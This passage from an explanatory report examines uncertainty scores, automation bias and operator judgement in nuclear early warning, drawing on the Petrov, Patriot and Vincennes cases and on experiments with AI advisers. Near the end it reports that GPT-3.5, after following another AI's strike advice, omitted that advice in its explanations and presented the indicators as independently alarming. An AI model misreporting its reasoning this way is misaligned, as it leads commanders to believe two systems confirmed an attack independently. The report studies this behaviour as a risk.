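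There are enough of these examples to check a very high score. As with the radar's false confirmations, testers need about 3,000 "missile" labels without a mistake to show an error rate below one in 1,000. At the rate Hayes gives for quiet shifts, crews could collect that many in 150 to 500 shifts. Simulation can supply more, because engineers understand the physical laws that govern missiles and can compare their simulations with test flights. Probasco and colleagues consider simulation far less dependable for social and political decisions, which follow no such laws.

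This evidence covers whether an object is a missile and, to a large extent, where it is going. It doesn't cover the prior probability of an attack or the chance that satellites and radars would share an error during a serious alarm. Single launches on ordinary days also don't show how well software would handle hundreds of plumes while an enemy was jamming the radars. A military could therefore truthfully report a well-tested score of 99.9 percent that an object is a missile without having a tested score for whether the country is under attack.

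### What one score leaves out

In the invented example, the probability of an attack after both sensors have reported is 90 percent if their errors are independent and 9 percent if the errors may have a shared cause. If engineers don't know which is true and give the two possibilities equal weight, a well-designed system should report about 16 percent rather than the midpoint of about 50 percent.

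The correct method is to average the two rates at which the radar confirms false satellite alarms, 0.001 and 0.1, and then apply Bayes' rule. The average is 0.0505, so the radar's likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.0505, or about 19. The odds of an attack after the satellite alarm were 1 to 101. Multiplying those odds by 19 gives 19 to 101, a probability of about 16 percent.

The answer is closer to 9 than to 90 percent because false confirmations are much more common when the sensors share errors. Out of 100 million occasions, the radar would confirm about 940 real attacks whether or not the errors were shared. It would also confirm 100 false alarms if the errors were independent and 10,000 if they were shared, or 5,050 on average if the two cases were equally likely. A confirmation therefore raises the probability of shared errors from 50 to 91 percent. Even engineers who were initially 90 percent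 sure that the errors were independent should report only about a 46 percent chance of a real attack.

An officer who sees "16 percent" can't tell where it came from. The same score could follow a satellite alarm alone, before any radar could report, if a tense week had raised the prior probability to about 1 in 5,300. In that case the officer should wait for the radar, because its report will change the probability to about 99 percent or about 1 percent. If both sensors have already reported, the officer needs to know whether they share a fault. Knowing this would change the probability to 90 or 9 percent, but engineers might need days to find out, as they did in June 1980.

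### Ranges, sets and "don't know"

Software can express its doubts in other ways, but each depends on an assumption that may fail in a nuclear alert.

| Output | Guarantee | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Range from varying the inputs, such as "9 to 90 percent" | Contains the right probability | The true inputs lie within the values tried |
| Set of possible labels, or range of values, from conformal prediction | Contains the truth in a chosen share of cases, such as 95 percent | New cases come from the same process as the test cases |
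| Disagreement among several models | None | The models disagree about unfamiliar objects |
| "Don't know" below a chosen cutoff | A chosen accuracy among the remaining answers | New cases resemble those used to choose the cutoff |
| Separate share for ignorance | None | The software can recognize when it lacks evidence |

The range from 9 to 90 percent is the simplest of these, and it shows how much the result depends on whether the sensors share errors. The range is very wide, and its guarantee holds only if the inputs are correct. If the prior probability could also be anywhere from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000, the range would extend from 0.1 to 99.9 percent.

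Conformal prediction uses past cases to decide how many possible answers to report. Suppose engineers run a classifier on 1,000 tracks that it didn't train on, and the correct label receives a score of at least 10 percent in 950 of them. For a new track, the software lists every label that scores at least 10 percent. If it gives 70 percent to "ballistic missile", 25 percent to "space launch" and 5 percent to "aircraft", it reports "ballistic missile or space launch". About 95 percent of these lists will contain the correct label, provided the new tracks come from the same process as the old ones. Rudner and Toner warn that this assumption often fails in practice and that users often can't detect the failure.

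The guarantee also holds on average across all cases, which makes it weak for rare events. If one case in 100,000 were an attack, software could leave "attack" out of every set and still include the right answer 99.999 percent of the time. Engineers can require 95 percent coverage for attacks separately, but they would need examples of attacks to set the cutoff.

Another approach is to train several models and measure how much their answers differ. The models tend to agree on familiar inputs and differ on unfamiliar ones, and Rudner and Toner report that the approach often works well in practice. However, the models may all make the same mistake. For example, five networks that learned to recognize an attack from the same simulation could agree completely on a wrong answer because they all learned the simulation's errors.

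A program can also withhold its answer when its confidence is low. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning* (Dietterich, 2024) calls this selective classification. If the program that classified 100 tracks answered only when its confidence reached 95 percent, its accuracy would rise from 77 to 85 percent, but the crew would have to classify the other 40 tracks. This division of labor is sensible on an ordinary day, but in a real attack nearly everything might be unfamiliar, and the program could withhold its answers when the crew had the least time to classify tracks itself.

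Some software reports ignorance as a separate quantity. Wan, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, simulate a surveillance team in which a program identifies objects in pictures from ground robots. As in Dempster-Shafer theory, the program can leave part of its belief, u, uncommitted. If u is above a threshold, the program asks a human analyst for prior probabilities and uses them to fill the gap:

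probability of a label = belief in the label + prior probability × u

For instance, the program might assign 0.3 to "hostile" and 0.1 to "harmless", leaving u at 0.6. An analyst whose prior for "hostile" is 1 percent would then get a final probability of about 31 percent, while one whose prior is 50 percent would get 60 percent. The advantage is that both can see how much of the answer came from their own prior. But the program still has to estimate u, and the simulation mainly tested defenses against infiltrators, so it is weak evidence that such estimates are accurate.

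In theory, Bayesian neural networks could measure uncertainty better by treating every parameter as uncertain. Rudner and Toner explain that an exact calculation would represent the model's uncertainty accurately but is impossible in practice for modern networks, and that approximations aren't guaranteed to be accurate. They still think methods designed to measure uncertainty help in most settings. Engineers can also correct an overconfident classifier by dividing all its raw scores by a fixed number. For example, dividing raw scores of 6, 3 and 0 by three lowers the confidence in the top label from 95 to 67 percent. Engineers choose the number using test data, so the correction may be wrong for an attack that doesn't resemble those data.

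### How well language models state their confidence

A language model can state its confidence when a user asks, but this is a different kind of score. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that the stated figure is just more generated text, because the model has learned how people express confidence and not how often they are right. This is a good reason not to trust the figure without checking it. Some models are fairly well calibrated anyway, though the published tests use quizzes, life expectancy and mathematics rather than missile warnings.

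According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models trained to follow instructions report almost complete confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they are right. Because these scores hardly ever change, they cannot help an officer judge whether a model's answer is correct.

Calibration varies much more among larger models. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested 11 models, which stated an average confidence of 88 percent but answered 79 percent of questions correctly. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. In one test, they guessed a person's age at death from the person's sex and minimum age. They stated a 34 percent chance of being within a year, but the real chance, based on life tables, was about 10 percent. On this test, models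 that reason step by step before answering had an average calibration error of about 4 percentage points, compared with 15 for the others. An ambiguous missile alert would be a hard question, so overconfidence on hard questions matters more here than the overall average.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been in a particular place. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 of a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25 percent. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and one of the newest, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was the worst calibrated by a wide margin.

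Strong models can still be badly overconfident about the hardest problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chances of solving open problems in geometry. Its estimates for 87 problems averaged 62 percent, but it solved only nine, or 10 percent. The model had picked problems that it gave at least an even chance, which would tend to favor overestimates. Its estimates were still useful for ranking, since it solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75 percent or higher but only five of the other 70. A score like this could help a crew decide which of many reports to check first, even though they should not read it as a probability.

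The wording of the request can also change the score. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open-weight models and found that training them to follow instructions made their answers more accurate but their confidence less reliable. The models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points depending on the measure of confidence. Presenting the model's answer as the user's improved calibration without retraining. If larger models behave the same way, an officer who asks a chatbot how sure it is of the assessment it has just written will get a higher figure than a colleague who pastes the same text into a new conversation.

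## What operators did when a warning system reported certainty

A person still has to decide whether to believe a score, however well engineers calibrate it. In 1983, a Soviet officer correctly rejected a satellite warning that carried the highest reliability rating. In 2003, American Patriot air-defense crews accepted wrong classifications and shot down two friendly aircraft. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner although the ship's sensor data were largely accurate.

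### The Soviet false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker near Moscow that received data from Oko, the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. Tensions were high because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner on September 1, killing all 269 people aboard. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled that a siren howled and the word "launch" appeared on a large red screen. The system rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". A minute later the siren sounded for a second missile, then a third, fourth and fifth, and the screen changed to "missile strike".

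The satellite had probably detected sunlight. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) reconstruct what happened from the positions of the sun and the satellite, which was almost 32,000 kilometers up. Soviet designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most reflected sunlight. That night, however, the sun, the satellite and an American missile base in Montana lined up, and high clouds could have reflected sunlight toward the satellite. As each cloud began to do so, the system reported another launch. They call this a guess, but it fits what the Soviet Union apparently did the following year, which was to begin using a satellite that viewed the same missile fields from a very different angle. It is harder to reconcile with an account from Chatham House, a think tank in London, that Petrov checked other Oko satellites and their readings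 matched, because the alignment should have affected only one.

Petrov gave several reasons for his disbelief in interviews over the years. Some were better evidence than others.

| Reason for doubt | Strength as evidence |
|---|---|
| There were only five missiles, and he expected a massive first strike | Strong, if he was right about American plans |
| The missiles all came from one base | Also depends on American plans, but fits a single local cause such as glare |
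| Other operators had detected no missiles | Weak at first, because radars could detect missiles only about 15 minutes before impact and bad weather prevented a visual check |
| The system was new and officers thought it had been rushed into service | Fairly strong, because a high false-alarm rate makes any alarm weaker evidence |
| The reliability rating seemed too high for the conditions | Strong, but only for someone who knew the software |
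| He had a gut feeling that the United States would not attack this way | Hard to assess |

The number of missiles can be treated like any other evidence. In the invented example, the probability of attack after a satellite alarm during a crisis is 50 percent. Suppose that 1 in 20 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. The small number would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.1 and lower the probability of attack to about 9 percent.

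But an enemy might have reason to fire only a few missiles. In January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a single Norwegian research rocket on a path like the one an American missile would take to blind their radars with a nuclear explosion. Forden also points out in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that the glare might have produced hundreds of reported launches instead of five. Petrov's reasoning would then have favored a real attack, even though the alarm would still have been false.

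Petrov needed unusual knowledge to suspect the "highest" rating. An alert had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he doubted that a real target could pass them all under those conditions. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was deputy head of the department of combat algorithms and spent most of his time fine-tuning Oko's software. He was on duty only because a colleague was sick. An officer without his background would have had little reason to find a perfect rating suspicious, and might have trusted the alert more because of it. Even Petrov put the odds that the alert was real at 50-50, and he had to wait 23 minutes to learn that no missiles had landed.

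Accounts differ on what Petrov told his superiors. The BBC reports both that he decided not to report the alarm and that he telephoned army headquarters to report a malfunction. In Forden's version, he refused to pass the alert on, while Chatham House writes that he reported a false alarm. These versions may be compatible, since he could have reported a fault without confirming an attack.

It is also unclear whether his superiors already had the warning. Forden and colleagues think the system may have sent it to the General Staff automatically, because Petrov's later account suggests officers there were calling him for more information. In that case, he was advising people who already knew of the alarm.

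The BBC describes Soviet retaliation as "almost certain" if Petrov had confirmed the attack, but in Podvig's account of Soviet procedure, the General Staff would have issued a preliminary command and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Petrov may therefore have prevented a dangerous increase in readiness rather than a nuclear war.

### "Flash" or "launch"

Oko's sensors had measured only bright infrared light. The words on Petrov's screen were interpretations of it.

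| Wording | Meaning | Basis that night |
|---|---|---|
| "Flash" (not displayed) | A sensor detected bright light | Direct measurement |
| "Launch" | A missile has taken off | Inference from the light |
| "Missile strike" | The United States is attacking | Inference from several supposed launches |

Horowitz and colleagues argue that "launch" and "missile strike" conveyed too much confidence and encouraged automation bias. "Flash" would have reduced that risk but required an extra step of interpretation. The change from "launch" to "missile strike" is good evidence for their argument. If sunlight at one angle caused all five reports, the last four added little evidence of an attack. The system nonetheless switched to a more alarming phrase, as if each report were independent. If the display had shown five flashes from one missile field, with the sun in line behind them, an officer might have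 looked for a single cause.

The wording might also make little difference. Crews who train to detect missiles might soon read "flash" as "launch". In a real attack, interpreting the word would take time. Horowitz and colleagues report that Chinese officials worry more about missing an attack than about a false alarm, so they might prefer "launch" to avoid that delay. A display could show both the measurement and the software's interpretation, though a hurried officer might read only the interpretation. Petrov's case can't settle whether the wording matters, because he saw the overconfident words and disbelieved them.

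### Patriot crews and wrong classifications

The Patriot missile system can be set to fire only after an operator approves, or to fire automatically unless an operator stops it. On March 23, 2003, local time, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both men aboard. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly toward them. They checked for the coded radio reply that identifies a friendly aircraft and received none. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

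The software had matched the Tornado's descent to criteria that covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, which the inquiry found far too broad for a war against Iraq. The aircraft's identification equipment had failed, probably because of a power fault that gave the two men aboard no warning, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification method. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew lacked a full picture of the airspace. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had followed procedure and fired in "perceived self-defense".

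Commanders then told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby, so that a person would check again before the system could fire. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied Patriot since the 1970s, writes that this precaution failed in April, when radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode and a launcher fired at once. With no missile to hit, the interceptor struck a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's simpler finding that two batteries and a command center all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. In both accounts, several people made the same mistake, and their agreement was no protection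 because the same kind of system had misled them all.

Patriot's classifications could be right nearly all the time and still be dangerous. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the period when Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The batteries also shot down two aircraft by mistake, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. But because there were so few real targets, those mistakes made up two of Patriot's 11 engagements, and most nuclear alarms are false for the same reason.

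Patriot's automatic mode was poorly suited to these conditions. Hawley traces it to Safeguard, a missile-defense system the United States built for nuclear war, in which far fewer of the objects overhead would have been friendly. He had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper that the automatic mode would cause the Army problems.

These cases are good evidence of automation bias, since crews had learned to trust the software and accepted its mistakes. But distrust alone would not have been enough, because the crew that shot down the Tornado had little other information to check the symbol on their screen against. The officer in the F/A-18 case misunderstood what the system would do with an order, which is a different problem from believing a false track.

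The Army later taught crews to question Patriot's classifications, but Hawley reported that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. He also thinks it unreasonable to expect people to watch a reliable machine for long periods and then intervene within a minute.

### The Vincennes and the data nobody checked

On July 3, 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that Aegis, the ship's combat system, had worked as designed and collected accurate sensor data.

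The first misidentification came from an ambiguous signal. An operator checking the aircraft's identity received a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the equipment's search area did not automatically follow the aircraft an operator had selected. The code never appeared again, but the label "F-14" stayed. One officer suggested the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the ship's combat information center disputed the label.

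In the last minute or so before the ship fired its missiles, another crew member repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending toward the ship, though his own readout would have shown it climbing steadily. Without checking the readout on his own console, the officer responsible for air defense passed these reports to the captain, Will Rogers. He later explained that he had "no reason to doubt them". Investigators called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested that stress had led to "scenario fulfillment", in which people reject information that contradicts what they expect.

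Rogers was watching the gunboats on a large display that could not show an aircraft's altitude in real time. He had heard of the possible threat about four minutes before he decided to fire and had less than a minute to make the final decision.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because an attacker could have struck from the airliner's true altitude and the aircraft had not answered repeated warnings. Crowe still recommended putting vital information, including whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, on the large display.

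The crew of the Vincennes trusted each other's reports over an accurate instrument. A general instruction to distrust the machine might have helped the Patriot crews, but it would have been useless or harmful here. The air-defense officer needed to check one number on his console. Three other crew members supported the report that the aircraft was descending, but investigators could not establish whether they had concluded this independently. Their agreement may have been another case of counting the same evidence more than once.

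### The limits of case evidence

These cases show that people can reject a false alarm, accept a false classification or misread accurate data, but they can't show how often each happens. Researchers keep returning to a small number of events. For example, *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defense operators, examines the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns and the destruction of two other airliners, over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020.

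The known air-defense cases also overrepresent people who trusted a machine too much. A shootdown leads to an inquiry, but a Patriot operator who quietly rejects a wrong classification may leave no public record. Hawley mentions reports of near-misses in the 1991 Gulf War, but they are only anecdotes. Nuclear alarms have the opposite bias because all of them have been false, so Petrov's success can't establish whether his method would have recognized a real attack.

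The accounts are retrospective as well. Petrov kept silent for ten years, and Chatham House relied mainly on his later interviews because information about the incident was secret. By then he knew the alarm had been false, which may have made some of his reasons seem more decisive than they were at the time. The written record may be no more reliable, since the BBC reports that he was reprimanded for mistakes in that night's logbook. The Vincennes inquiry shows how quickly memory can go wrong. Its hearings ended 16 days after the shootdown, yet several witnesses described a descent that never happened, and investigators needed the ship's data tapes to discover the error.

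Knowing the outcome can also distort an inquiry. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case because it concluded that he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight bias. The Defense Science Board adds that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents.

None of the cases shows what a different display would have changed, because each crew saw only one. The Vincennes case gives some reason for caution about assuming a better display would have helped, since the correct altitude was already in front of an experienced officer who didn't look at it. Showing the altitude on the large display might have helped the captain, or he might have kept his attention on the gunboats. American officers in 1979 and 1980 had direct sensor data that contradicted the false warnings, but they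 also had different training and procedures from Petrov's, so comparing them with him can't isolate the effect of the display. Isolating it would take an experiment in which similar people face the same alarm on different displays.

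## Experiments on how people weigh a machine's warning

Researchers have run several controlled experiments on how people respond to a machine's advice, varying the advice or the machine's track record but not the display. One experiment simulated a nuclear crisis, while others used simpler tasks, such as telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Participants often followed the machine when it was wrong, but some also rejected good advice.

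### A nuclear warning that the data did not support

The experiment closest to a nuclear alert comes from an undergraduate thesis, which Tao Burga summarizes in *AI-nuclear integration*. Burga asked 113 people to work through five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea. Each crisis came with 25 early-warning indicators, ranging from "no abnormalities" to a sudden near-silence in communications that might precede an attack. Participants had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the probability of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first with nuclear weapons.

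One group saw only the indicators. Two other groups also saw a risk assessment based on the same indicators. They believed a language model trained on military data had produced the assessment, but Burga had manipulated it. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In one AI group, the assessments roughly matched the outcome all four times. In the other, the AI failed once by rating a plainly calm crisis as very high risk.

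In the fifth crisis the indicators did not look dangerous, but the AI put the probability of a North Korean launch at 67 percent and recommended a preemptive strike.

| Group | Chose a nuclear strike | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| AI that had been right four times | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
| No AI | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |

The headcounts are the only ones that fit both the percentages and the total of 113 people. The experiment was small, so although the difference between the reliable AI and no AI is statistically significant, it amounts to eight people, and the true gap could be anywhere from about 5 to 41 percentage points. Most people with the reliable AI still refused to strike.

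The AI also led participants who had seen only accurate assessments to raise their own estimates of the risk, even though the indicators pointed the other way. Across the five crises, people tended to strike once their own estimate passed about 61 percent. The AI's figure of 67 percent was just above that, so anyone who adopted it would probably have favored a strike. The number alone might have been enough to prompt a strike, but Burga always showed it with the recommendation, so the experiment can't separate their effects. That would require another group that saw "67 percent" and no advice.

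Burga also did not include a group with a human adviser. People might have followed the same assessment just as often if it had come from a trusted analyst, in which case the result would reflect deference to advice in general and not automation bias. Some deference was also reasonable, because an AI that has been right four times may well weigh 25 indicators better than a hurried person. The strike itself is harder to justify, because even if the 67 percent estimate was correct, there was a one-in-three chance that North Korea was not about to launch.

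About 68 percent of participants reported no significant relevant expertise, and only 9 percent had a military affiliation. They were forecasting an attack from general indicators, whereas a warning crew assesses missiles that sensors may have already detected. Burga thinks the real effect could be smaller, because officials might take more care when lives are at stake and may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. It could also be larger, because officials would be under more stress, their software might analyze thousands of indicators that they couldn't check, and they might have trusted it for years instead of four rounds.

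Burga also gave the survey to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times for each condition. Neither model chose a strike in the fifth crisis without the AI's advice. With the reliable AI, GPT-3.5 did so nine times and GPT-4 four times. In five of its nine strikes, GPT-3.5's explanation left out the AI's advice and described the indicators themselves as dangerous. A commander who read that explanation would think two systems had independently found signs of an attack, when GPT-3.5 had followed the other AI. Developers have long since replaced both models, but newer ones are still worth checking for this behaviour.

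### Who follows the advice

In a much larger experiment, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested whether knowledge of AI makes people more or less likely to rely on it. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, they surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. The samples represented each country's adult population, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers.

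Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more rounds with seven or ten seconds for each. They gave an answer, received a suggestion from an adviser, and could then change their answer. The adviser was an AI or a human analyst, and had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. The suggestion was right or wrong at random. In some rounds, participants got no suggestion and had to keep their first answer.

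Horowitz and Kahn measured each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answers after AI advice 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent for people with somewhat more background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

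The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it has weaknesses. The differences are modest, and something else about people with a background in AI may explain them, since Horowitz and Kahn couldn't assign that background at random. Few participants were near the top of the scale, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. Changing an answer also wasn't always a mistake, since half the suggestions were right. Better evidence that knowledge helps comes from people who had done badly in practice. Among them, those with more background in AI were better at accepting good corrections and rejecting bad ones.

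The comparison with human advisers is relevant to Burga's result because it shows that a preference for machines can't explain all of the deference in such experiments. Participants changed their answers most often for a human analyst with extensive training. But when the adviser was still in testing, they followed the AI more often than the human.

Soldiers might respond differently from the public. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. They measured mistakes in the easier rounds, where participants could check the adviser's answer against a guide.

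| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

These percentages are shares of all the rounds counted, including those in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues also looked only at rounds with wrong advice. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, they estimated that cadets followed the wrong advice 8 percent of the time, still less than half the public's 18 percent.

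The figures for rejecting correct advice are less reliable. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer. But their totals of 516 rounds for cadets and 1,592 for the public are close to the 524 and 1,560 expected if they had counted every easy round with AI advice. In that case, someone who answered correctly, saw the AI agree and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice, so the true rejection rates could be much lower.

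Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI helped the cadets, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets scored 77 percent during practice, against 52 percent for the public, and took the survey three years later, after ChatGPT had made AI far more familiar. On balance, the cadets also disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed. The cadets were students identifying aircraft, not experienced officers assessing a missile attack.

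A review of experiments in other fields also suggests that results from the public may not apply to professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. All four studies without the bias used experts doing work like their own, and three others that used such experts found only weak bias. Warning crews are experts too, but they have never had to recognize a real nuclear attack, and a president may have little practice with warning data of any kind.

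### Why people follow a machine

One possible reason people accept a machine's advice is that it saves effort. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this with 2,784 people who checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Half only had to mark wrong figures as incorrect, while the others also had to enter the right ones. The second group let more errors through but also made fewer unnecessary corrections, so its overall accuracy didn't fall.

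The effect was small, but disagreeing could take much more effort in a warning center. An officer who accepts a score may only have to pass it on, while one who doubts it may have to call the radar sites and defend the delay. But saving effort doesn't explain every missed error. Beck and colleagues found that people caught 82 percent of simple errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the rules for the data. More effort might not help an officer who doesn't understand how the software produced its score.

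Another explanation is that people come to trust an AI that has succeeded before. Burga's experiment supports this directly, because the two AI groups received the same warning and differed only in what they had seen the AI do before. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Such trust could be misplaced in a warning center, where crews would build it on harmless events rather than serious alarms.

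Beck and colleagues made the AI's first three figures either all right or all wrong and, unlike Burga, found no clear effect on how people treated the next seven. The results probably differ because Beck's participants had to notice the early errors themselves, whereas Burga told people how each crisis had ended. The general attitude of Beck's participants to AI mattered more than its early accuracy. People who liked AI missed more of its errors, and skeptics were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures.

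People may even follow a machine that has no record of success. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants a rapid series of images marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember which mark it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer, and they decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, and they never learned whether it was right.

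In a laboratory experiment with 135 people, participants changed their answer 58 percent of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those rounds fell from 72 to 54 percent. In an online experiment with 423 people, participants changed their answer 67 percent of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent, which is worse than guessing.

Doubt about their own judgement seems to have been a major reason participants gave in, and an ambiguous missile alert would create the same kind of doubt. Holbrook and colleagues found that participants who gave in had been about 50 percent confident in their first answers, compared with about 66 percent for those who held firm. Online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people who had got every practice round right changed their answers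 after AI advice 18 percent of the time, while those who had got none right did so more than 25 percent of the time.

People may also check less carefully because they feel that the machine, its designers or the next officer will share the blame, an effect known as diffused responsibility. This explanation fits a warning system in which several people handle each report, but there is less evidence for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability. None of the experiments by Burga, Holbrook, or Horowitz and Kahn varied who would have to answer for a mistake. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a chance of a bonus for accuracy, which made no clear difference. But the bonus was only 75 pence, for the top tenth of participants, so it is a poor substitute for responsibility for a nuclear decision.

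Time pressure could strengthen all of these tendencies by leaving less time to check. Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and others in which people relied more on an AI's initial suggestion when they had less time. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds. However, those rounds had a shorter time limit and aircraft that were harder to see, so the time limit may not have been the cause. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people who took longer missed fewer of the AI's errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Burga gave everyone the same time limit, so the experiment didn't test whether more time would have prevented any strikes.

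### Why people reject a machine

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Beck and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst and others, who found that people rejected algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms did better than humans overall.

Losing trust in an AI after a mistake can be reasonable if its record is short. Suppose an officer thinks an AI is equally likely to be good, meaning right 95 percent of the time, or useless, meaning right half the time. After four correct assessments, the probability that it is good rises from 50 to 93 percent. If one of the four is wrong, it falls to 41 percent. After 100 assessments with one mistake, the officer should still be almost certain that the AI is good, so rejecting its advice because of that mistake would be algorithm aversion.

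Burga's participants had a record of only four assessments, so one failure was good reason for doubt. But the experiment can't show whether they became better judges of the AI or just less willing to listen to it, because the AI was wrong in the fifth crisis and both reactions would have led to the same choice. Distinguishing the two reactions would require another crisis in which the indicators looked calm and the AI correctly warned of an attack. The same problem limits what the experiment can show about training with deliberate failures. Such training might prevent a launch on a false alarm but also lead officers to dismiss a real warning.

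People may also be less willing to trust a machine when its mistakes could kill. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes researchers who found strong algorithm aversion in military decisions, especially when civilian casualties or other collateral damage could be high. Explaining the AI's advice reduced the aversion. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military moral dilemmas, several participants doubted that a computer could understand morality, and none who had a robot adviser described following it blindly. Their accounts are weak evidence of how they behaved, since people may not notice how much advice has influenced them.

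These results seem to conflict with those of Holbrook and colleagues, whose participants usually gave in to the robot even though they were deciding whether to kill. The kind of question may explain the difference. Holbrook's participants had to remember a symbol they had seen for less than a second, and they thought a robot would be better at this. In a moral choice, by contrast, people can reject a machine's advice without doubting its ability to recognize images. A nuclear alert involves both kinds of question, so a president might trust software to identify a missile but refuse its advice to retaliate.

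Kahn and colleagues use the Vincennes as an example of the harm aversion can do, writing that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew rejected this. The US Department of Defense's investigation supports a weaker claim, that Aegis had collected accurate data and an officer failed to check it, which is different from reading the data and refusing to believe it.

Rejecting a warning is also right much more often in nuclear early warning than in these experiments. Horowitz and Kahn designed their advisers to be right about half the time, whereas every nuclear attack alarm so far has been false. An officer who doubts an alarm may seem averse to the machine but may be giving proper weight to how rare attacks are.

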